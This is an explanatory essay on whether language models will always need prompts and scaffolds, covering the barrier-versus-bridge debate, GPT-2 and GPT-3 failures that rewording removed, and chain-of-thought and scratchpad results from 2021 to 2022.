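# Whether language models will always need prompting and scaffolding

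## What prompts and scaffolds are, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to answer questions, write software and carry out long jobs on a computer. How well a model does at a task depends partly on its prompt and its scaffold. The *prompt* is the text the model is given to continue or answer. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that feeds it text, runs its tools, stores its notes and calls it again. Models have often failed at a task and then succeeded when someone reworded the prompt or built a better scaffold. Some researchers see this as a sign of a lasting gap between language models and general capability, while others think prompting and scaffolding are temporary aids that better training will replace.

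### How a model continues text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(x_k | x_1, …, x_{k−1}). Multiplying these probabilities for each token in a string gives the probability of the whole string, as *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) sets out. To produce text, a small program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

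Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, gives the example of the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was", which a model continues with "Neil Armstrong". The user wants a fact about the Moon landings, but the model computes which words are likely to follow the prompt, given the human writing it learned from. The most likely continuation of a question typed on its own may not be an answer. Shanahan explains that developers commonly make an answer the likely continuation by putting a hidden passage before the question. The passage introduces a conversation between a person and a knowledgeable AI agent and shows a couple of questions with their answers.

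Even this simple chatbot is more than a model. Shanahan (2024) points out in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the bare model does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, and that people use "language model" for both. Much of the disagreement about scaffolds comes from that double use.

A model gets its probabilities from training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into stages. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, whenever its predictions are wrong. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. *Post-training* then shapes how the model answers, reasons and uses tools. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad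 ones. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Developers have used reinforcement learning to make *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps (a *chain of thought*) before the final answer without being asked.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Prompts and scaffolds change the model's input but not its weights.

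### What a scaffold adds

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) define a scaffold as any procedure A that can call a fixed model M, a definition broad enough to cover every case. They write the combined system as A[M]. Fine-tuning is not scaffolding because it changes M itself, a distinction also made on the introductory site AISafety.info.

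Many engineers call the same thing a *harness*. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reserves *scaffold* for what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and *harness* for the program that runs the loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds the two hard to separate in practice, because the running program keeps reassembling the instructions. The wide sense, which covers everything the model needs and does not itself supply, is the useful one for this dispute.

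Scaffolds vary a lot, but most of what goes into them is instructions, tools, or ways of managing memory. The software places standing *instructions* before whatever the user types. A model cannot run a calculator or open a web page itself, so to use *tools* like these it writes a request in an agreed format. The scaffold carries out the request and pastes the result into the model's input. A model also keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold provides *memory* by sending the earlier conversation again each time, and it may also store notes in files. The model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its *context window*, so on a long job the scaffold may replace the history with a summary, which is called *compaction*.

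Repeated calls to a model turn token-by-token prediction into hours of work, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) puts this function at the centre of its definition. A simple loop calls the model, runs the tool specified in its output, and calls the model again. A more elaborate loop uses one call to plan the work, others to do it and another to criticise it.

The last heading is *selection among answers*, in which the scaffold chooses from several attempts by the model. Suppose a model gets a certain multiplication right 20 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent. The probability that ten attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 per cent. If the scaffold can recognise a right answer, it therefore raises the success rate from 20 to about 89 per cent. If it can't, it might take the most common answer, which helps only if the right answer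 turns up more often than any particular wrong one.

### Three things a prompt can do

A prompt can state the task, draw out an ability the model has, or supply part of the solution. These functions are easy to confuse because each can turn a failure into a success. The product 48 × 73 = 3504 can illustrate the differences.

The prompt "What is 48 × 73?" only states the task. Even this helps, because the characters "48 × 73" alone could be the size of a poster in centimetres, and a model might sensibly continue with a remark about frames. That response wouldn't show whether the model can multiply, since it never attempted to. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, call a prompt that names a task without explaining it a direct task specification. It works only if the model has already learned the task.

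The prompt could also include the instruction "Work in steps before giving the answer." This adds no information about 48 or 73, so the model still has to find a way to split the problem, work out the parts and add them up. If it now reaches 3504 after getting the bare question wrong, the instruction has *drawn out an ability*. Reynolds and McDonell explain why this might happen. When the answer has to come first, the model must settle it in a single pass through its network. When the model writes steps, each line becomes part of the input for the next pass and serves as scratch paper. Giving the answer first is hard in multiplication because the answer begins with its leading digit, which can depend on carries from the digits to its right.

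The remaining prompt reads "48 × 70 = 3360 and 48 × 3 = 144. What is 48 × 73?" The person has chosen how to split 73 and done both multiplications, leaving only 3360 + 144. The prompt *supplies part of the solution*, so a right answer is evidence that the model can add. One could test whether the model can also multiply by introducing an error. Given 48 × 70 = 3260, a model that only adds will return 3404, while one that can multiply might catch the mistake.

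A rough way to tell this sort of help from a request to work in steps is to check whether the same words would serve for the next problem. "Work in steps" also applies to 61 × 87, but the two partial products are useless there. Many prompts fall in between. The advice "split the second number into tens and units" contains no results but does give the method. A solved example with other numbers (36 × 50 = 1800, 36 × 2 = 72, so 36 × 52 = 1872) also gives the method, and it shows what kind of answer is wanted. Putting several such examples before the new case is called *few-shot prompting*, and how much of the solution the examples supply has to be judged for each set.

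A model can also get help that nobody wrote down. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) warns of the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from people. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" after the wrong answer, 3404, but not after the right one, 3504, has done the checking for the model. A scaffold that selects among answers also does the checking, but openly, and one with a calculator does the multiplication as well.

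### Three questions that the dispute runs together

**Do prompts and scaffolds reveal ability or add it?** Some cases are clear. Clarifying an ambiguous question reveals ability the model already has, while giving it a calculator adds ability. Reynolds and McDonell argue that even solved examples often help the model locate a task it has already learned, without teaching it anything new. Working in steps is harder to classify. One can say that the model could always multiply in writing, or that it lacked scratch paper and someone provided it. Gai and colleagues suggest that a scaffold might help by enlarging what the model can effectively compute, correcting errors, or breaking the task into parts that make sense on their own. Only some of these seem to reveal existing ability.

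A model's failure at a task is also weak evidence that it lacks the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) observes, in a discussion of fine-tuning, that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical from behaviour alone, and the same applies to prompting. Evaluators call the difference between a measured score and the best reachable one the *elicitation gap*.

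Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, think it is a mistake to look for a model's ability "in isolation". A model is a probability distribution, and it produces no answer until someone adds a prompt and a way of picking tokens. They compare it to a program, whose speed one can only measure on particular hardware. This seems right about what a test measures, but we can still ask which successes persist when the prompt or scaffold changes, and which depended on the one in use.

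**Does the need for them shrink as training improves?** It could, if a model trained on transcripts of scaffolded runs learned to do the same work without the scaffold. Gai and colleagues ask whether a student model trained on the transcripts of a scaffolded system, A[M], can match A[M] on its own. The answer depends on what the scaffold is for. Some parts compensate for a weakness, such as a planner for a model that loses track of a long job, and better training might make them unnecessary. Other parts give the model access to things that training can't provide, such as today's bank balance. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) note in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* that changes to the weights do not by themselves supply new tools, lasting memory or the coordination of several calls. The claim that models will always need scaffolds is true but not very interesting if it is about access, so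 the dispute is over whether they will always need them to compensate for weaknesses.

**Does a system that needs prompts and scaffolds count as general?** Using an aid does not settle the question, since a person who multiplies on paper can still multiply. Lehmann and Vahdati focus on who adapts the aid, because they take general intelligence to require learning useful new skills efficiently in unfamiliar situations. If an engineer has to study the system's failures and redesign the scaffold for each new task, the engineer is doing the learning and passing the results to the system by hand. By that standard, needing a different hand-built scaffold for every task is a serious objection to calling a system general. Using a single plain scaffold for every task is no objection, and a scaffold that the model builds for itself counts in its favour.

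### Lasting barrier or temporary bridge

François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, makes the best short argument for the *lasting barrier* position. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), he compares a language model to a database of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing, with the prompt as a search key. Asking a model to "rewrite" a text conveys the same task as asking it to "rephrase" the text, so a system that understood the request would do equally well with either word. Because people have to look for the wording that works better, the prompt must be acting as a search key. The argument extends to scaffolds. If people must supply the plan, the checks and the recovery from errors, then they are the ones doing the planning and checking.

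The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati raises a related doubt. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) contrasts right answers that come from memory and pattern finding with principled reasoning. A model might produce 3504 because the product appeared in its training text, which would not help it with a product nobody had written down.

Holtzman and Tan instead argue that a model is sensitive to wording because, when it has little context, it uses every hint about who is writing and why, including word choice. If they are right, Chollet's observation is correct but the conclusion does not follow, because more context or better training could remove the sensitivity.

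The *temporary bridge* position starts from how engineers build scaffolds. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote that every component encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. If developers can also train models on whatever works, each successful technique helps produce a model that no longer needs it. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) describes this as "Post-training ate the harness." In *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems*, the blogger leehanchung (2026) lists the usual parts of a scaffold, such as planning loops, retry rules, compaction and judges for when to stop, and expects the next generation of models to absorb almost all of them. *Harness as a Language* (2026) recommends training the model inside a minimal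 loop that lets it write code and direct copies of itself, so that it learns to build the rest of the scaffold.

The bridge position predicts that removing a single component from a scaffold will hurt performance on the same task less with each new model. Eventually the removal should have no effect, or should improve performance where an old component has begun to get in the way. The instruction "work in steps" should stop making a difference. The remaining scaffold should mostly provide access to tools and stored information, and the models should write any further structure they need.

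If the barrier is real, the quality of new models' answers should still vary between requests that mean the same thing. New models should also do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of task than the same models do with a scaffold that a person has adapted to the task. This gap should reappear with each new kind of task, even after training has removed it for earlier ones. The barrier could still exist if users stopped writing prompts, because software could search for the right wording out of their sight. According to The Decoder's *Prompt engineering in LLMs is finding the right vector program*, Chollet expects prompt engineering to remain critical as models evolve, but thinks that software can automate it.

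The Anthropic engineer's view fits neither camp neatly. The engineer expects some scaffolding to matter less over time, but also expects stronger models to make harder tasks worth attempting, with new scaffolds to suit. On this view, the space of useful designs "moves" rather than shrinks. If so, counting how much scaffolding people use will not settle the dispute, because the total could hold steady while every individual component falls out of use. It is more informative to compare how much scaffolding successive models need on the same task, and how much a given model needs on tasks unlike those it trained on. Both sides can accept that the need shrinks in the first comparison, but they disagree about the second.

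## Failures of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that a different prompt removed, 2019 to 2021

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights trained only to predict the text of web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues got it to summarise news articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each one. People online often write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary, so adding it made a summary a likely continuation of the text.

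GPT-2's summaries averaged 21.40 with the hint and 15.03 without it on ROUGE, which measures how much of the wording overlaps with a summary that a person wrote. That is a large gain from a six-character hint, but three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and the first three scored 31.55. The summaries also confused details, such as how many cars had crashed. So the hint got GPT-2 to attempt the task, but GPT-2 still did it poorly.

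Another test asked for the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.66 per cent right. Most of its wrong answers were words that could sensibly continue the sentence but not end it, and nothing in the input showed that the sentence had to end there. When Radford and colleagues filtered out very common words, which seldom end a sentence, accuracy rose to 63.24 per cent. The model was unchanged, so about ten points of the original failure came from that missing information.

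For translation, GPT-2's prompt contained several pairs, each with an English sentence, an equals sign and the same sentence in French, and ended with an English sentence and an equals sign. This was few-shot prompting before the term became common. GPT-2 produced translations, but they were poor. From English into French it scored 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, which was slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. From French into English it scored 11.5, after training on only about 10 megabytes of French that a filter had failed to remove.

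### Solved examples in GPT-3's prompt

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, tested it on each task with three kinds of prompt. The zero-shot prompt contained an instruction and no examples, the one-shot prompt included one solved example, and the few-shot prompt included as many as would fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. Anything GPT-3 picked up from the examples was available only while they were in the prompt.

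Across 42 benchmarks, average accuracy rose steadily with model size in the zero-shot condition and faster in the few-shot condition, so larger models benefited more from examples. This counts against the expectation that scale alone would make prompting unnecessary. However, OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so an instruction on its own was just more text to continue, and examples showed much more clearly what should come next.

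More examples did not always help. Reynolds and McDonell later got better French-to-English translations from a template with no examples, just "French:" followed by "English:", than from the ten-example prompt format in OpenAI's paper. One explanation is that the model treated the ten pairs as a story to continue rather than a pattern to copy. If so, OpenAI's published score depended partly on its prompt format.

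### The failures that Marcus and Davis published

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published a list of GPT-2's mistakes in January 2020. For example, when a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did the same for GPT-3 in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. It lists six failures, each meant to show a gap in common sense. OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts.

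In the best known of the six examples, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks fine, but you have a cold and can't smell anything. You are thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw. In a third, someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette, and GPT-3 changed the subject to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

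Marcus and Davis expected readers to reply that a different prompt would work, so they tried one. They introduced a series of questions about mixtures, some dangerous and some not, repeated the grape juice story, and offered two options. GPT-3 chose "This is a safe mixture." They still thought GPT-3 had learned how words go together but had very little sense of what they mean. They also noted that a user cannot know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

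The reworded prompt is weaker evidence than it looks, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Replacing the grape juice with bleach in that prompt would help show whether the answer depends on the liquid. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reports that comparison for the original wording. When bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant was added to the juice, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked these answers as successes. With grape juice, it wrote that the drinker died. GPT-3 may have been finishing a story that sounded like a poisoning, whatever the liquid was. In that case, neither the grape juice answer nor the bleach answer shows whether GPT-3 classed the liquid as a poison.

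The full list also shows how much depended on chance. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into picking each token, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most likely one. Summers-Stay ran nearly every prompt both at zero and at a more random setting, and at least two of the six prompts published as failures had succeeded at the other setting. The answer with the door and the table saw came from temperature zero, while in the more random run the table was taken apart. In the lemonade example, the cremation association came from the more random run. At temperature zero the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass, which is reasonable enough.

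Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had thrown out every prompt that the game handled well, without recording how many there were. The totals therefore can't give a failure rate for GPT-3. But every prompt they kept had failed in the game, and nearly half the tests succeeded when Summers-Stay ran the prompts on GPT-3 directly.

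The blogger Scott Alexander revisited both sets of failures in *My Bet* (2022), using a newer version of GPT-3. He first ran nine of the GPT-2 prompts word for word and counted between five and seven right answers. Since the wording had not changed, these successes came from a better model. He then reworded two of the remaining failures. One was "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", which both GPT-2 and the newer GPT-3 completed with "Spanish". Marcus had wanted "English", because Trenton is in New Jersey. But Americans don't usually tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a fair guess at how a real sentence like this would end. When Alexander asked instead for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

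The other case was about keys left at a pub near an army base. The original prompt ended "My keys are now", and GPT-3's completion placed them in a purse. Alexander asked directly where someone's keys would be if the person left them on a table in a bar and went home, and GPT-3's answer was that they were on the table. This is less convincing than the Trenton case, because the new version also cut most of the story, which made the problem easier.

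Alexander also reran the six published GPT-3 failures unchanged and scored the newer model at four and a half out of six. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only old failures can reveal improvement but never decline. They reran 80 of their examples, including old successes, and got 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate was 50 per cent, up from 45 per cent in 2020, and they agreed that the errors had become subtler and less bizarre. But GPT-3 also got worse on some examples. In 2020 it correctly worked out that six frogs on a log, minus two and plus three, make seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

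### "Yo be real"

In July 2020 Kevin Lacker reported that GPT-3 answered simple factual questions well but answered absurd ones just as readily. It said that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that the prompt should describe the AI in the conversation, because GPT-3 was only predicting what that AI would say. His prompt introduced a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples. GPT-3 then answered "yo be real" to questions such as how many bonks are in a quoit.

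Cammarata had not tried many prompts and admitted that this one might have worked by luck. Arram Sabeti therefore ran a larger test, described in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), with more examples in the prompt and the temperature at zero. GPT-3 correctly classified 29 of 36 sensible questions and 14 of 15 nonsense questions. The one nonsense question it missed was "How do I calculate the volume of a square?", which also fools people. Most of the sensible questions it misclassified were ones that nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Caesar.

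Some of the errors came from the prompt. GPT-3 at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", and Sabeti noticed that both examples in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense questions. After Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions, GPT-3 explained hard drives correctly. The 29 includes this corrected answer. Sabeti didn't fix every error. One of the nonsense examples asked where rocks learn to play the piano, and GPT-3 then rejected a question about where people learn to play it. It also rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows. GPT-3 had apparently learned partly what nonsense is and partly which words appeared in the nonsense examples.

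Cammarata's prompt also warned GPT-3 that some questions might be nonsense. Questions in ordinary text nearly always have answers, so a model that continues such text is likely to answer a nonsense question too. A student in an exam may likewise try to answer a meaningless question, assuming the examiner meant something by it. GPT-3 could tell most nonsense questions from sensible ones after a warning, but it didn't in Lacker's test, which gave none. This matters to anyone who can't warn it about every kind of bad question.

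Davis suspected that GPT-3 was distinguishing ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it would also say "yo be real" to questions that were odd but meaningful. Davis (2022) tested this after a user of the forum LessWrong reported success with a similar prompt. Davis considered that prompt flawed because "yo be real" is also a natural reply to someone who asks about a detail you couldn't know. The retest therefore allowed three kinds of reply, with an example of each: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense.

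GPT-3 still rejected meaningful questions. It said "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It also said "I don't know" to some very easy questions, such as whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Of the seven answers it gave, five were right. Davis concluded from this very small sample that GPT-3 was probably better than chance at telling the three kinds of question apart, but was not reliable.

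Davis also tried some of the same questions with the forum user's exact wording, which didn't mention "I don't know". GPT-3 rejected the same meaningful questions as before, and gave wrong answers to the ones it had previously answered with "I don't know". The extra option had therefore prevented some false answers but also produced needless "I don't knows", so changing the prompt changed which errors GPT-3 made without eliminating them.

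### What one success proves

In July 2020, after weeks of experimenting with GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern drew a general rule from cases like these: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." In the overwhelming majority of cases, Gwern wrote, a prompt and settings that worked eventually turned up, and "the failure was mine".

The rule works because a right answer is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a wrong one. A model can fail because it lacks the ability, because it continued the prompt as if it were a joke, because the examples in the prompt were misleading, or because sampling picked an unlucky token. A right answer that would be hard to guess has far fewer explanations. Suppose the answer to a question is a single number, and a model that can work it out gets it right one time in ten with a clumsy prompt, while a model that can't work it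 out gets it right one time in a thousand. A right answer is then 100 times as likely from the able model, but a wrong answer is only about 1.11 times as likely from the unable one (0.999 divided by 0.9). With these figures, it takes about 44 wrong answers to cancel out one right answer.

Enough failures can make it likely, though never certain, that a model lacks an ability. Failures across many prompts of different kinds are much better evidence than failures on a single prompt, because one misreading of that prompt could have caused them all.

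The asymmetry also depends on the answer being hard to guess. A model that lacks the ability will still get a yes-or-no question right half the time. If a model that has the ability but gets a clumsy prompt is right 60 per cent of the time, a right answer favours ability by 1.2 to 1 and a wrong one counts against it by 1.25 to 1, so a failure is slightly stronger evidence than a success. In Davis's retest, GPT-3 correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but it also answered "Yes" for 7 April. Anyone who had stopped after the first question might have credited GPT-3 with knowing the date.

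A bigger problem is that "the model can do it" can't be disproved if it means that *some* prompt would make the model succeed. There are endlessly many prompts, so however many failures a critic reports, a defender can say that the next prompt might work. The definition also allows prompts that contain the solution, such as "The answer is 3504. What is the answer?" A testable claim has to exclude such prompts and limit the search, as in "Someone who doesn't know the answer will find a working prompt within twenty attempts." Evaluators later developed formal tests of this sort. Gwern's own claim was weaker than the slogan, because an overwhelming majority still leaves some cases where no working prompt turned up.

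The probabilities behind an answer are also more informative than the answer alone. When Sabeti asked GPT-3 about bonks and quoits, the model gave "yo" a probability of about 36 per cent as the first token, and "A", which led to an ordinary answer, about 18 per cent. At a higher temperature, a fair share of runs would have named a number of bonks, and any single run would have looked like plain success or plain failure. An even split between right and wrong answers that persists however many examples the prompt contains is much better evidence of a missing ability than a single wrong answer.

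The person writing the prompt can also bias the evidence. Someone who knows that grape juice is harmless can keep rewording the question until GPT-3 agrees, and then stop. If each answer were a coin toss, five rewordings would produce at least one right answer 97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.5^5). Critics can select results too. Marcus and Davis's filter kept only prompts that had already failed once, and Davis (2022) disclosed leaving out of *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* about ten runs of one story in which GPT-3 had answered correctly. A prompter can also give away part of the answer without noticing, as the questioners of the horse Clever Hans did. The two "How" questions in Sabeti's prompt gave a hint of this kind, but it pointed towards a wrong answer.

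Marcus and Davis's reply is strongest when the user doesn't know whether the drink is safe. One prompt gives "dead", the other gives "safe", and the user can't tell which is right. Gwern's rule may establish that the right answer was somewhere in the model, but the user still can't get it out without already knowing it. For the larger dispute, whether a working prompt exists matters less than whether a person has to know the answer to find that prompt. A user can write a general request to write out the steps without knowing the answer, unlike a frame built around one glass of juice.

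### Prompts that work without making sense

A prompt that works on many questions may not work for the reason its writer had in mind. Webson and Pavlick tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021), using a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to join the two sentences. Some were proper instructions, such as "Are we justified in saying that" before the second sentence. Others were misleading, such as asking whether the text was sports news, or irrelevant, such as a remark that bonito flakes spoil the stock if they boil for more than a few seconds. A last group added no words.

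Webson and Pavlick adjusted the weights of the smaller models on between 4 and 256 solved examples in each template. They left GPT-3's weights alone and put the examples in the prompt. In every model they tried, irrelevant templates, such as one about bonito flakes, worked as well as proper instructions, with no practical difference at any number of examples. If models read prompts as people do, proper instructions should have worked better. Each model did clearly worse with at least one kind of misleading template than with proper instructions, but which kind varied from model to model. Templates with no added words did far worse than all the others. For GPT-3 with 16 examples, the only difference that mattered was whether the template had any added words.

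The models may have ignored the instructions because the examples had already made the task clear. A person who had seen 16 solved cases might ignore a remark about fish stock too. The zero-shot tests partly rule this out, because the models had only the instruction to work from. GPT-3 and most of the others scored barely above chance, so the instructions had conveyed almost nothing. The exception was T0, a family of models trained on dozens of datasets rewritten as prompts. The T0 model with 3 billion weights did well without examples, but it did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones.

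A right answer may show that the model can tell whether one sentence follows from another without showing that it understood the request. Webson and Pavlick did find one model, T0++, whose zero-shot scores differed across all the kinds of prompt. It had trained on more datasets than the rest of its family, which suggests that training can make a model more sensitive to a prompt's meaning. However, T0++ still did suspiciously well when the prompt asked for something else.

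## Asking the model to write out its steps, 2021 to 2022

Between late 2021 and late 2022, researchers at Google and several universities measured how much it helps a model to write out its steps before answering. The gains were often large on problems that take several operations, and on some tasks larger models did better than small ones only when they wrote out their steps. Writing out steps helps partly because it gives a model more computation than answering at once.

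### Scratchpads

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained models to write out their steps in a *scratchpad* before answering. For 29 + 57, the model adds 9 and 7, writes 6 and carries 1, then adds 2, 5 and the carried 1 to get 8. The models had 2 million to 1 billion weights and were trained on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models that used the scratchpad could do these additions, while models that gave only the answer failed at every size. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training, the scratchpad models improved with size and the others failed completely.

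A much larger model, with 137 billion weights, improved with a prompt alone. The task was to evaluate polynomials, such as −7x² + 7x + 5 at x = 1, given four solved examples in the prompt. The model got 8.8 per cent right when the examples gave only answers, and 20.1 per cent when they showed each term worked out before the answer.

Nye and colleagues also asked this model what short Python programs would output. In the scratchpad, it wrote each line in the order the program would run it, followed by the value of every variable. The scratchpad raised accuracy from 11 to 26.5 per cent on simple machine-generated programs, with three solved examples in the prompt. The second figure depends on lenient scoring, because the model kept calling the final value "v0" where the examples called it "output". It would have scored roughly zero under the original rule.

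On one test, the model at first did worse with a scratchpad. After training on 374 tasks with human-written programs, it got 5.1 per cent of new tasks right with a scratchpad and 10.3 per cent without. Nye and colleagues then added about 17,000 programs that the model had generated, along with records of what happened when a computer ran them. The score with a scratchpad rose to 17.3 per cent, and the score without it fell to 5.1 per cent. The model had to learn how to write out a program's steps, and 374 tasks were too few to learn it from.

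Most of the benefit of a scratchpad seems to come from writing the steps while solving the problem, rather than from the extra information that worked solutions provide in training. Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These models did no better than ones that had never been trained on the steps.

### Worked solutions in the prompt

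Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got similar gains on ordinary word problems without any training. They used few-shot prompting, but added a few sentences of reasoning to each solved example. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only final answers. When they also showed reasoning, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

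Nearly all the arithmetic tests used the same eight examples. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, writing out the steps raised the score of Google's PaLM with 540 billion weights from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. A version of GPT-3 rose from 15.6 to 46.9 per cent, and Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, from 19.7 to 63.1. Scores on problems that need only one operation improved little or not at all. On one set of these, GPT-3's score fell from 90.9 to 88.8 per cent.

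Asking the model to write out its steps also changed the effect of model size. Wei and colleagues tested five sizes of Google's LaMDA on MultiArith, a set of word problems that need several operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Weights in LaMDA | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|
| 420 million | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 2 billion | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 billion | 5.2 | 2.4 |
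| 68 billion | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| 137 billion | 7.6 | 44.9 |

With standard prompting, shown in the middle column, making the model more than 300 times larger barely improved its score. In the right-hand column, where the models wrote out their steps, the two largest pull far ahead. The three smaller ones did worse with steps than without, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. So the larger models had an ability that the smaller ones lacked, but it didn't show up with the standard prompt. Wei and colleagues concluded that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, which is Gwern's rule applied to scores across a range of model sizes.

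Suzgun and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*. Their selection of particularly hard tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, became known as BIG-Bench Hard. One task, Web of Lies, gives a chain of statements such as "Ann tells the truth. Bob says Ann lies. Cal says Bob lies", and asks whether the last person tells the truth. With the usual solved examples, PaLM scored about 50 per cent at every size, no better than guessing. When the examples included written-out steps, its score rose from about 45 per cent at the smallest size to nearly 100 at the largest.

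These examples supply part of the solution, since they show a method. Wei and colleagues say so about two artificial tasks, tracking a coin through a series of flips and joining the last letters of the words in a name. In both tasks, the examples contain the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new names. But the model had to extend the procedure when the names were longer than those in the examples. After examples with two-word names, the largest PaLM model got 94.8 per cent of three-word names right and 63.0 per cent of four-word names.

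Results also depended on who wrote the examples. On the coin task, LaMDA scored 99.6 per cent with one author's worked examples, and 77.5 and 71.4 per cent with those of two others. In an early trial on reversing a list of five items, two authors could not write a working prompt despite their best efforts, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. This fits Chollet's view that people must search for the right prompt.

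### "Let's think step by step"

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples. They put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let the model continue. A small program then fed the question and the reasoning back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". They mostly used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent on MultiArith and from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K.

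With few-shot prompting, the same model scored only 33.8 per cent on MultiArith when given eight solved examples without steps, far below its score with the one sentence. When the eight examples included steps, it scored 93.0 per cent, higher than with the sentence alone. The sentence contains no method for any particular problem, so the model must have learned one in training.

Some of the published gains came partly from the format of the answers. In the coin task, which asks whether a coin is still heads up after four people have each flipped it or left it alone, adding "Let's think step by step" raised accuracy from 12.8 to 91.4 per cent. But 12.8 is far below chance, which suggests that many answers were not in the expected form. When Kojima and colleagues repeated the test with a plainer closing phrase, accuracy was 53.8 per cent without the sentence and 87.8 with it. On StrategyQA,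 a set of yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, the plainer phrase removed the apparent gain. Accuracy had risen from 12.7 to 54.8 per cent in the original test, but in the repeat it was 54.3 without the sentence and 52.3 with it. The gain on MultiArith was almost the same with either phrase.

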